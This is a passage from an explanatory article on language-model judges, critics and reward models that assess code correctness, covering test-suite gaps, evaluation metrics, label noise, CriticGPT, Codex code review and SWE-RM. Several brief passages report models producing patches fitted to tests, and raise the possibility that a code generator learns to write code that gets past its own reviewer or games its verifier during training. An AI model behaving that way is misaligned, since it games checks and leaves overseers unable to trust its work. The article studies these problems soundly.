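# Language-model judges and learned critics of code correctness

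## Judging code without running it on every input

A language-model judge of code is a large language model that reads a program and a description of what it should do, then estimates whether the program is correct. Developers use such judges to review changes, to pick the best of several programs a model has written for the same task, and to supply the reward for training code-writing models. The usual way to check a program is to run it on test inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, but this covers only the inputs someone thought to include.

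Suppose a model is asked to write a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. In the Gregorian calendar, a leap year must be divisible by 4, and a century year must also be divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. The model writes a function whose whole body is `return year % 4 == 0`, which checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. The function passes a test for every year from 2001 to 2099, but it is wrong because it reports 1900 and 2100 as leap years. Anyone who knows the century rule can see the fault without running the code, because the line has no case for century years.

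### What tests leave unchecked

The leap-year function fails on three years in every 400, so a tester who drew a hundred years at random would miss the fault nearly half the time. A function that takes text, lists or the contents of a database has vastly more possible inputs than one that takes a year, and any finite test suite covers only a tiny fraction of them. Researchers who study automated program repair (software that fixes bugs in other software) therefore distinguish plausible patches from correct ones. A patch, meaning a change to existing code, is "plausible" if it passes a given test suite. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, describe correctness as the broader claim that the patched program behaves as intended across its whole operating range.

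Real patches go wrong in the same way as the leap-year function. *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (2025) describes a bug whose correct fix was to make a text pattern match "mb" at the end of a string instead of the start. The model's patch got the pattern wrong but passed every test, because no test used an input such as "mb123", which the patch handles incorrectly.

How often wrong programs pass their tests depends a good deal on the kind of task. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write tougher tests for 106 problems from AtCoder, a programming-contest site. They ran these tests on 20,375 human submissions that the site's official tests had accepted. One agent's tests exposed 589 wrong programs (2.9%), and five agents' tests together exposed 906 (4.4%). Each of these 906 fails on an input that the problem statement allows.

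Patches to real software seem to fare worse. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source Python projects, each with tests that decide whether a patch resolves it. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened those tests, which then rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the originals, or about 20%. In a manual review of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and another 35 handled the main case but missed edge cases. *EviACT* (2026) presents a repair system and reports a hand audit of 100 of the system's passing patches. The auditors judged 78 correct and 12 fitted to the tests without being general repairs, and could not decide on the other 10.

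The highest figure comes from *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026). *SWE-Proof* used a language model to search for inputs on which patches by Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, behaved differently from the developers' own fix. The share of the 500 issues counted as solved fell from 85.0% to 58.2%, so about 32% of the patches that had passed no longer did. The paper reports the drop as 26.8%, measured against all 500 issues. The 32% figure may overstate the problem, because a patch can differ from the developers' version and still be acceptable. In an earlier study that Wu and colleagues describe, people examined 77 patches with suspicious differences of this kind. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide on the other 51.

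### What reading adds

A program's text determines its behavior on every input. A reader who notices that the leap-year function has no century case can tell that it gets 1900, 2100 and 2200 wrong without running it on any of them. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls judging code by reading it "execution-free judging", and notes that it also avoids the slow and costly work of setting up an environment to run thousands of candidate programs.

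The reader still has to know the rule that the code breaks. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the word "invariants" for the implicit rules for how a piece of software should work. The century rule is one that appears many times in every large model's training data. But the invariants of a company's billing system may be known only to its developers, so a judge must infer them from the surrounding code.

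A model may be useful as a judge even when it could write more tests instead, because the two skills differ. In an experiment in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models that read one program at a time reached an F1 of 0.74 to 0.90 (a score from 0 to 1 that falls both when a judge accepts wrong programs and when it rejects correct ones). When the models wrote test suites for the same kind of task, the suites caught 94 to 99.8% of wrong programs but accepted only 19 to 42% of correct ones, because the tests were far too strict.

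Formal proof is the other way to cover every input. A programmer states the required behavior in a logical language, and software checks a proof that the code always satisfies the statement. The main difficulty is getting the statement right. Ma and colleagues found that giving Claude Opus 4.8 a correct statement raised the share of issues it solved from 85.0% to 95.1%, but asking it to write its own brought no gain. Only 56% of the model's statements passed an audit, and most of the rest failed because they covered only part of the required behavior. The leap-year function shows how an incomplete statement can let errors through, since it provably satisfies "whenever the function returns true, the year is divisible by 4". A judge doesn't need such a statement, but its verdict is only an estimate.

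### Kinds of judge and kinds of question

Judges differ in what they return. A critic describes suspected errors in words, for example that the function returns true for 1900. CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to detect bugs, is an early example. A reward model returns a number. Developers typically build one by adding a layer to an ordinary language model and training it on examples of good and bad code until the output tracks quality. *SWE-RM* (2025) presents a reward model for software patches and uses its scores both to rank finished patches and as feedback while training a generator, the model that writes the code. In self-verification, a model judges its own code, and the verdict can take any form.

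Judges also differ in what the user asks them to do. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 42 studies, distinguishes point-wise judging (one program at a time), pair-wise judging (which of two is better) and list-wise judging (a ranking of several). When Jiang and colleagues had ten models score programs one at a time from 1 to 5, the correct and incorrect programs for the same problem tied about half the time. Pair-wise judging forces a choice, and random guessing is then right 50% of the time. But the choice shows only which program the judge rates higher. A sensible judge would pick the leap-year function over one that crashes, even though the leap-year function is also wrong.

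Best-of-N selection uses a judge to rank N generated programs and keeps the top-ranked one. It can succeed only if at least one of the N programs is correct. Jiang and colleagues tested this method with five programs per problem, and counted a success only if the judge preferred a correct program to every incorrect one.

### Measuring a judge

Two error rates describe a judge that accepts or rejects single programs. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong programs that it calls correct (many papers call this the false-positive rate). The false rejection rate is the share of correct programs that it calls wrong. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, report both rates for every judge they test. Both are needed because a judge that rejects every program has a false acceptance rate of zero.

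A critic is naturally evaluated on the bugs it reports. Precision is the share of its reported bugs that are real, and recall is the share of real bugs that it reports. A critic that correctly reports one bug in a large codebase and nothing else may have perfect precision but almost no recall.

Scores need different measures. AUC is the chance that the judge gives a random correct program a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A judge is calibrated if its scores match how often programs are correct, so that about 80% of the programs it scores at 0.8 are correct. Expected calibration error is the average gap between score and correctness, calculated by grouping programs into bins by score, comparing each bin's average score with its share of correct programs,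 and giving fuller bins more weight. *SWE-RM* argues that picking the top program well is too weak a test of a reward model, because reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding some of its outputs over others) uses every program's score as feedback, including the scores of mediocre programs.

Users most want to know how many accepted programs are wrong, which none of these measures gives. That number depends on how many programs were wrong to begin with. For example, an imaginary judge might have a false acceptance rate of 25% and a false rejection rate of 10%, and review 1,000 programs that have already passed their tests.

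| Out of 1,000 test-passing programs | If 80% are correct | If 50% are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 720 | 450 |
| Wrong and accepted | 50 | 125 |
| Correct and rejected | 80 | 50 |
| Wrong and rejected | 150 | 375 |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 6.5% | 21.7% |
| Share of rejected programs that are correct | 34.8% | 11.8% |

The judge is equally good in both columns. In the first, where 20% of programs are wrong, close to what the audits of repository patches suggest, it cuts that share to about 6.5% among the programs it accepts, but it also rejects 80 correct ones. In the second, more than a fifth of the programs it accepts are wrong. If 97% of the programs are correct, roughly the AtCoder figure, fewer than 1% of accepted programs are wrong, but about four in five rejected programs are correct. A developer who has to investigate each rejection may soon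 stop reading them.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, writes the same arithmetic as a formula. If *c* is the share of programs that are correct, the judge accepts a share

*c* × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − *c*) × false acceptance rate.

Subtracting *c* gives the judge–truth gap, the share of programs that the judge accepts minus the share that are correct:

(1 − *c*) × false acceptance rate − *c* × false rejection rate.

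Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, write solutions to programming problems and then judge its own solutions. About 30% were correct, and the gap between the share it accepted and the share that were correct was 27.5 percentage points, so it accepted nearly twice as many as it should have. A judge with a gap near zero can still make many errors, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. In the first column of the table, the gap is −3 points, but the judge still accepts 50 wrong programs.

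### Where the labels come from

All of these measures require knowing which programs are correct, and most studies use tests to decide. Jiang and colleagues label a program good if it passes every test in LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, and bad if it fails any. That rule labels the leap-year function good, so a judge that rejects it for ignoring centuries is marked wrong and one that accepts it is marked right. Xie and colleagues object to the same convention in test generation, where a new test is counted as faulty if it exposes a wrong program that passed the existing tests.

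The distortion can be large. In the first column of the table, the judge rejects 230 programs, 150 of them correctly. A study that took its labels from the tests would count all 230 as false rejections and report a false rejection rate of 23%, when the true rate is 10%. The problem is harder to correct for false acceptances, because such a study can measure false acceptance only on programs that fail some test, which testing would have caught anyway. It would not measure how well the judge detects faults that the tests miss. Those faults might be harder to see, since they tend to occur in rare cases, or they might be as obvious as a missing century rule.

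For contest problems, the labels are probably good enough for most purposes. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.5% of a sample of 101 LiveCodeBench programs were wrong but passed the tests. In the paper's own check, the contest site LeetCode rejected 4 of 216 repairs that had passed the tests, though LeetCode's verdict also comes from a test suite, a longer one. The objection is serious for repository patches, where perhaps one label in five is wrong.

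Building a test suite carefully reduces the chance that it misses a bug but does not eliminate it. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) studies commit-first judging, in which the judge must write its own answer before it uses the one it is judging. The researchers wrote sixteen deliberately broken programs to check their hidden test suite, which caught fifteen. The sixteenth reorders a list that belongs to the calling code, and the only test for that behavior happened to use a list that was already in order.

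Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some of the broken tasks have tests so thin that incomplete fixes pass. Others have tests that demand implementation details the task never mentions, so correct code fails. A judge that accepts this code then appears to have made a false acceptance.

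Researchers have three ways around the problem, all imperfect. One is to insert bugs on purpose and label the code according to the known change. Jin and Chen pair each of more than 700 short tasks with a correct and a buggy version, drawing on collections of inserted and known bugs. Researchers can then measure a judge's false acceptance rate directly, but an inserted bug such as a swapped operator may look very different from the mistakes a code generator makes unprompted.

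Known historical bugs are more natural. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Anthropic gave models old source code containing 21 bugs that developers had since fixed. It counted a bug as found when the model's input made the fixed and unfixed versions behave differently. However, a model may have learned the fix from its training data, and a set of historical bugs includes only those that somebody found.

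The remaining option is to have people check what the judge reports. Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of the 23,019 possible vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had flagged in open-source projects, and confirmed 1,726 of them, or 90.8%, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). This is weaker evidence of precision than it looks, because the firms probably did not receive a random sample. It also doesn't measure recall, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the projects contain. People also sometimes disagree about what counts as correct. In one study that Wu and colleagues describe, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, five developers to a patch, and all five agreed on only 118.

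## The case for critics that describe the bugs they find

A judge can reject the leap-year function with only the word "wrong", or it can add that the function returns true for 1900. A reader can check the longer answer by calling the function with 1900 and confirming that 1900 was not a leap year. With only the verdict, the reader has to find the fault independently or trust the judge. Supporters of critics base their case on this difference, and they usually add the broader claim that finding a fault in code takes less work than writing correct code.

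### Why checking might be easier than writing

Jan Leike, who managed the OpenAI team behind CriticGPT, explained the broader claim in full in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems whose work is hard to evaluate. He argued that if evaluating work is easier than producing it, a person with an AI assistant has an advantage over an AI generator of similar ability and can keep supervising as tasks get harder.

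Leike draws evidence from many fields. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some solutions are quick to check but very slow to find. A paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet review committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

It isn't obvious that code belongs with these examples. NP is defined as a class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, so the conjecture helps only if checking code is quick, which is the point in dispute. A correct program has to work on every input, and Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide whether this holds for all programs. A reviewer can partly avoid this problem by rejecting any program that is too tangled to check, but code that looks simple can still hide a flaw. Leike concedes the point for code that reviewers dare not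 run because it might contain an attack. Rewriting such a program could be easier than finding what is hidden in it.

Later versions of the argument often assume that the checker can run the program. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but is quick to check. A person who clicks through the site is testing it, so the usual limits of tests apply. Language models also don't always verify better than they generate. *The Future of Facts* (2026), a study of factual questions, cites earlier work on other kinds of task where they seem to generate better than they verify.

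A critic's reader has a much smaller job than deciding whether a program is correct, because one bad input is enough to show that a program is wrong. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) illustrate the principle with code, where verifying a bug is easier than finding one. The critic searches for the bug and the person only has to confirm it, provided that the person knows what the right output would have been. That is easy when the program checks whether 1900 was a leap year, but may be hard for an unfamiliar billing system.

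However, written critiques protect users much better against false rejections than against false acceptances, because a person can check only what the critic reports. When the critic reports nothing, either the program is correct or the critic has missed a bug, and the user has no description to check. Protection against false acceptances therefore depends on the critic's recall.

### The experiment with summaries

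OpenAI's work on critics began with short summaries. Saunders and colleagues trained language models on human examples to summarize one aspect of a passage and to point out flaws in such summaries. They then asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary, either unaided or with eight of the model's critiques to read. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the others, sometimes hiding a flaw on purpose.

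People who saw the model's critiques listed about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. On the model's own summaries, they found something to criticize in 78% of cases, compared with 54% without help. They might simply have accepted whatever the model offered, so the researchers asked the writers of the misleading summaries to name the flaw they had hidden. Readers found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers also judged the criticisms that readers submitted and considered 71% valid with help and 73% without, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

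Saunders and colleagues also argue that recognizing an error is easier than avoiding it, in response to the objection that a model could have avoided any mistakes it understood. Their measurements partly support this. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but their ability to find faults in their own summaries improved even faster. The pattern was less clear on artificial tasks such as addition and sorting words, and the researchers saw no strong reason to think it holds in general.

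Another measurement is less favorable to critics. The researchers had a model write two answers to the same question. They then chose between the answers using either the model's own yes-or-no estimate of whether an answer contained flaws, or the flaws the model described, after a person had rated how serious they were. Choosing by the estimate gave better answers, and the difference did not shrink as the models grew. The models seemed able to detect flaws that they did not describe. Leike considered the difference surprisingly small but found it worrying that larger models did not close it.

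### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code. Its critic, CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family, read a programming request and ChatGPT's answer, then wrote a critique that quoted parts of the code and commented on each. The critiques were meant to help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI used those ratings to train ChatGPT by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so a bug that a contractor overlooked could teach the model to write similar bugs.

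The training needed code with known bugs, which contractors created by a process the team called tampering. A contractor took a working answer from ChatGPT, inserted a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had caught it in code review. In one example, a function makes a list of *n* separate empty lists, and the contractor changes its body to `[[]] * n`. The new code repeats a single list *n* times, so a change to any one of them changes them all. To keep the bugs difficult, the team asked contractors to confirm that an existing model critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this.

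The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because the contractor already knew of one serious bug, they could easily see which critiques had found it. Without a known bug, raters struggled to judge obscure complaints and often disagreed. When the team left the altered code out of the training data, the resulting critics did much worse in automated evaluations, even on bugs that nobody had planted.

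McAleese and colleagues used the rankings to train a reward model to predict how highly a contractor would rate a critique. They then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this reward model scored highly. They estimate that an ordinary ChatGPT model would have needed about 30 times as much initial training computation to do as well as CriticGPT on planted bugs.

After this training the critic tended to be cautious, with few false complaints but also many omissions. The researchers adjusted the balance with a method they called Force Sampling Beam Search. The program makes the model start a new quotation from the code, so that it has to comment on something, and samples four continuations. The reward model scores them and the program keeps the best two. It extends each of these in four ways and repeats the process until it has gone through four rounds and collected 28 candidate critiques.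 It finally picks the candidate with the highest value of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

Suppose one critique makes two comments and scores 1.0, while another makes five and scores 0.4. If the length modifier adds 0.1 per comment, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. If it adds 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. A higher modifier therefore favors longer critiques, which find more real bugs but also include more invented ones. The standard version of CriticGPT made four comments on average. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole data collection at each setting.

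### What CriticGPT found

The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. Although they could run the code and look things up, they caught substantially fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT or a suitably prompted ChatGPT. The researchers think this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, and secondarily because they didn't know particular Python libraries well and some bugs were difficult. They add that some people could surely do better than the models.

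The other test used natural errors, in answers that a contractor had already marked down for a clear fault. A table in the paper's appendix shows that raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. Both figures round to 63%, which the abstract gives for the comparison with humans and OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives for the comparison with ChatGPT.

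The same table shows that raters preferred critiques from people who started with CriticGPT's critique and edited it over those from unaided people in 60.4% of comparisons. The announcement's statement that people with CriticGPT outperform others 60% of the time rests on this figure, which measures raters' preferences rather than the number of bugs found. These preferences are more informative than taste alone because the raters had a description of the known bug and did not know who had written each critique.

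The teams of contractors and CriticGPT caught bugs at no higher a rate than CriticGPT alone, but they made fewer false or trivial complaints. CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people working alone, though less often than ChatGPT, and the teams fell between CriticGPT and people. For a given number of invented or trivial complaints, the teams covered the real problems more fully than any setting of the model alone. Contractors often deleted the model's comments and seldom added their own. Supporters of critics hope for this division of labor, in which the model searches for bugs and the person removes false claims.

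CriticGPT also found faults that people had missed. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases found that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating was similarly poor only 6% of the time. The two rates are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. About three-quarters of its flags led to no substantial change.

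A less familiar experiment in the appendix weakens the case. It used problems like those in programming contests, with a test suite to decide which solutions were right. Contractors had 20 minutes to tell a passing solution from a failing one without running any code. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers suspect an imbalance of effort, since they had sampled many solutions to get one that passed but had given the critic only one attempt at each. If they are right, a critic needs more compute for harder problems, which reduces the effort that checking saves.

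This experiment also came closest to testing what a user wants to know, which is whether the code is correct. The other tests measured whether a critique mentioned a known bug or pleased a rater. OpenAI intended better ratings to lead to a ChatGPT that writes better code, but the team assumed they would and did not test it.

Another doubt is whether training on planted bugs teaches a critic to find natural errors. The planted bugs were more severe than the natural errors and harder for people to find. Before the search step, CriticGPT learned to pass over kinds of error that contractors rarely planted. It could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural errors, although ChatGPT had had more training. A version of ChatGPT with a comparable amount of training did worse than CriticGPT on both kinds of bug, so the skill carried over to some extent.

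The natural errors, like any set of historical bugs, include only those that a person had noticed, but a critic would be most useful for finding bugs that people miss. The code was also short, with no multi-file projects, and most of the bugs could be traced to one place in the code. McAleese and colleagues list both limits.

Critics that describe bugs can catch some that a judge returning only a number misses. The team trained separate models to estimate the probability that someone had tampered with a piece of code, then looked at the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong. CriticGPT-style critics still caught the planted bug in about 54% of those cases. In the earlier experiment with summaries, the yes-or-no estimates had picked up flaws that the written critiques left out, so it isn't safe to assume that either method finds everything the other does.

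### When a comment is worth making

By late 2025, OpenAI had a critic in daily use. Its coding agent, Codex, can edit a project's files and run programs, and OpenAI had also trained it to review code. The reviewer checks pull requests, which are changes that programmers submit for review before they are added to the shared code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes CriticGPT as an influence on the reviewer's methods, but as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for deployment.

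Much of the difference comes from having users who can ignore the tool. Trębacz and colleagues argue that programmers will bypass a reviewer that wastes their time, so they accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision. They want the reviewer to favor comments for which this quantity is large:

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm).

Here P(correct) is the probability that the comment is right, and P(incorrect) is one minus that. C(saved) is the cost that a correct comment prevents. C(human verification) is the cost of checking the comment, which someone pays whether or not it is right, and C(false alarm) is the further damage from a wrong one. Rearranging the formula shows that a comment is worth making when P(correct) is greater than

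(C(human verification) + C(false alarm)) ÷ (C(saved) + C(false alarm)).

Suppose that checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm does as much harm as losing another 20. If a bug would waste two hours later, the probability threshold for commenting on it is 30/140, or about 21%. If it would waste 50 hours, the threshold is about 1%. For a clumsy variable name that would waste five minutes, the threshold is 30/25, which is more than 1, so the reviewer should leave out the comment even if it is certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues also say that correct remarks about style can have negative value.

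The formula helps explain why they want a different verifier for training. When a verifier scores code during a generator's training, nobody reads its individual complaints, so checking them takes almost no human time. If a false alarm also does only as much harm as losing two minutes, the threshold for the two-hour bug falls from 21% to less than 2%. Such a verifier should report almost anything suspicious. It can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer has to infer what the programmer intended.

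Trębacz and colleagues warn against using the same verifier to train a code generator and to help programmers. A programmer would find the training verifier far too noisy. During training, a generator optimized too heavily against its verifier may also start to write overcautious or stylized code.

### The gain from seeing and running the project

Earlier automated reviewers mostly read the diff, the list of lines that a change adds or removes. This is quick, but a line that looks harmless by itself can break something in another file. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives an example from Codex's own code, in which a cleanup renames a notification from `rawResponseItem/completed` to `rawResponseItem/done`. The new version compiles, but another OpenAI product listens for the old name and would stop receiving the messages, which a reviewer could not tell from the changed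 line alone.

To measure the value of context, OpenAI had experienced engineers grade comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5, OpenAI's general model at the time, found many important problems when it saw only the diff, but also raised many false alarms. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the whole repository and run code. Training it specifically for review improved the results again. A critic usually loses precision as it gains recall, as CriticGPT did when it wrote longer critiques, so a change that improves both is worth more than one that trades one for the other.

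The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from reading more code and how much from running it. Only the gain from reading supports the idea that a judge can work without running code. A reviewer that runs the code is relying on tests again, though it can choose them after it suspects a bug.

The grading was difficult. Trębacz said in the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that even very experienced engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment was right when they did not maintain the code. The code's owner can have the same trouble. Trębacz described several occasions when a comment on their own code looked wrong, but an hour's investigation showed it was right.

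That is a problem for the case for critics, which depends on a description of a bug being quick to check. If checking takes an hour instead of 10 minutes, the threshold for the two-hour bug in the example rises from 21% to 57%. It also means programmers probably dismiss some correct comments after a quick look.

### How often authors act on the comments

In practice, programmers change their code in response to about half of the reviewer's comments, according to Trębacz and colleagues. The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud, and the author changes the code in response to 46% of those comments. For comments on human-written pull requests, the figure is 53%. Across OpenAI's own engineering work, authors address 52.7% of comments with a change. More than 80% of reactions to comments are positive, and by October 2025 the reviewer was handling over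 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

The reviewer's precision would be about 50% if authors changed their code after every correct comment and never after an incorrect one. Neither condition holds. An author may make a harmless change because it is quicker than arguing, and authors at OpenAI often have Codex make the change for them. An author may also ignore a correct comment because the bug is unimportant or the comment looks wrong. Engineers at DoorDash, the delivery company, built their own code reviewer and warn that acceptance rates and thumbs-up reactions can make a reviewer look useful. They instead replay old pull requests to see whether the reviewer finds problems that people would act on.

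The seven-point difference between Codex-written and human-written code is therefore hard to interpret. The reviewer may be less accurate on code by Codex. But people may also understand a change they requested from Codex less well than code they wrote themselves, and so be less able to see that a comment is right. Trębacz and colleagues regard the reviewer as similarly effective on both. They offer the comparison as a rough check on whether the generator is learning to write code that gets past the reviewer, which is a real possibility because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code.

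A second experiment measured recall directly. The researchers collected problems that an earlier review model had found in OpenAI's code and that people had confirmed. They then varied how many tokens, the small units of text that a model produces, GPT-5.1-Codex could use for thinking. The reviewer still found a large share of the serious problems when limited to a small fraction of the tokens the generator had used to write the code. This is the best evidence in the study that checking code takes fewer tokens than writing it.

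But recall was lower on Codex-written code at every budget, and it fell faster as the budget shrank. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to check. Codex may already have removed its more obvious mistakes, leaving the difficult ones. Or a model may tend to overlook the same kinds of errors when reviewing code that it makes when writing it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but in either case checking saves the least when the model reviews its own work, which is a growing share of the code to be reviewed.

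The recall figures are probably too high. A model of the same general kind had already found each problem in the test, so the test left out problems that such models tend to miss. The test also could not credit the reviewer for new bugs. If a larger budget led to a new comment, a person would have had to decide whether it was right.

These limits matter most when the reviewer makes no comment. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. In the talk, Trębacz said that people had already begun to do this. The company reports fewer merged changes that later need a bug fix, but it gives no figures and had no comparison group.

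### Figures from 2026

OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) describes a recall test that avoids some of the circularity. Datadog, which makes software for monitoring other companies' systems, had Codex review old pull requests as if they were new. It chose pull requests that had contributed to incidents, whether or not any model had noticed the fault. All of them had passed human review. The engineers responsible said that Codex's comments would have made a difference in more than 10 cases, about 22% of those examined.

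A recall of 22% on bugs that people had missed is useful, but Codex still missed nearly four in five. The true figure may be lower, since the engineers knew what had gone wrong when they judged the comments, and a vague warning can seem accurate in hindsight. The sample was only about 50 incidents, and OpenAI published the result as a customer story. The story doesn't include a count of Codex's comments on harmless changes from the same period, so precision is unknown.

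In March 2026 OpenAI released Codex Security, a related tool that looks for vulnerabilities. It tests suspected problems in an isolated copy of the software before reporting them, which does part of the checking that the original case left to a person. Help Net Security's *OpenAI joins the race in AI-assisted code security* (2026) reports that the tool scanned more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) in 30 days and listed 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. These are counts of what the tool reported. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* adds that false-positive rates fell by more than 50% during the trial. It doesn't give the starting rate, so the fall could be from 80% to below 40% or from 10% to below 5%.

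Srikanth's figures from July 2026 concern invariants that a reviewer cannot easily infer. Programmers can now write such rules in a file called `AGENTS.md`, and Codex can cite the relevant one in a comment. For the renamed notification, the rule is to look for breaking changes to any event whose name begins with `rawResponseItem/`. In OpenAI's main set of tests, the reviewer found 98% of the required problems with the rules and 58.3% without them. The gap measures how much a critic can miss when it isn't told what the code is supposed to do.

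The 98% applies only to violations of written rules. Srikanth advises programmers to keep the rules few and narrow, because broad instructions easily produced false alarms. OpenAI also tested the reviewer on harmless changes and valid exceptions, but did not publish a false-alarm rate. Srikanth describes the system as an additional reviewer and leaves hard enforcement to tests and required human approvals.

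## The case for reward models that score code

A critic's comments are useful when someone reads them, but during reinforcement learning a generator produces far more programs than people could review, and the training algorithm needs only a score for each one. Tests can supply that score, but supporters of reward models argue that a learned score is often easier to get and more informative.

### The trouble with tests as a reward

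Running a repository's tests requires an environment with the right version of every library and a program that starts the tests and reads the results. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, note that automated tools can build such environments for only a limited share of repositories, and that many private or older codebases lack adequate tests. Most of the effort goes into this preparation rather than into running the tests. In their training runs, an agent took about 2,300 seconds on average to write a patch, while checking it with either tests or a judge took 41 to 180 seconds. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, add that relying on tests limits training to code that can run by itself, which is rare outside exercises and contests.

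A test suite also gives a generator little to learn from. Suppose the generator makes 16 attempts at a hard task and all of them fail. Every attempt gets the same reward, so the training algorithm can't favor one that was nearly right. A reward model could score that attempt at 0.4 and the others near 0.

Some tests are wrong. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team describes tests that check something unrelated to the task, and others that require the program to reproduce a typo from the original code. Training on such tests penalizes a model for writing correct programs.

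### How SWE-RM produces a score

Researchers at Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology built SWE-RM and released it in December 2025. It reads an agent's trajectory, which is the full record of the files the agent opened, the commands it ran, the results it saw and the edits it made, followed by the finished patch. The model is then prompted to answer YES or NO to whether the agent resolved the issue. SWE-RM runs no code, but its input can include the results of tests that the agent ran.

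A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before it produces one. *SWE-RM* converts two of these probabilities into a score:

exp(l_yes) ÷ (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no)),

where l_yes and l_no are the natural logarithms of the probabilities of YES and NO. Suppose the model gives YES a probability of 0.6, NO a probability of 0.2, and all other words the remaining 0.2. Then l_yes is about −0.51 and l_no about −1.61. Taking exponentials recovers 0.6 and 0.2, so the score is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. A judge that only wrote out its answer would return YES here and also when the score was 0.99.

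To train the model, the team collected more than 400,000 trajectories from three generators: Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They labeled each trajectory YES or NO by running the task's tests on the patch. They then dropped incomplete trajectories, those with faulty commands, and every task that no attempt had solved, since its tests might be unfair. They used the remaining trajectories, about 100,000, to train a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time, to predict the label.

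The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. If 75% of trajectories of some kind have the label YES, the model gets the lowest average penalty by giving YES a probability of 0.75 for each one. The score can therefore estimate the chance that a patch is correct, or at least that it passes the tests.

Each generator wrote 32 patches for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, and SWE-RM kept the patch it scored highest. This raised the share of issues solved from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for Qwen3-Coder-Max. The best competing method that wrote and ran its own tests reached 54.6% and 67.6%. SWE-RM also did better than its competitors on patches by OpenHands-LM-32B, which had supplied none of SWE-RM's training data.

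Part of the advantage came from being able to read long trajectories. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the model could score only 12.5% of the trajectories, and selection for the stronger generator reached 67.4%, barely better than a random choice. With 256,000 tokens, it could score all of them.

### Why a good selector can be a bad reward

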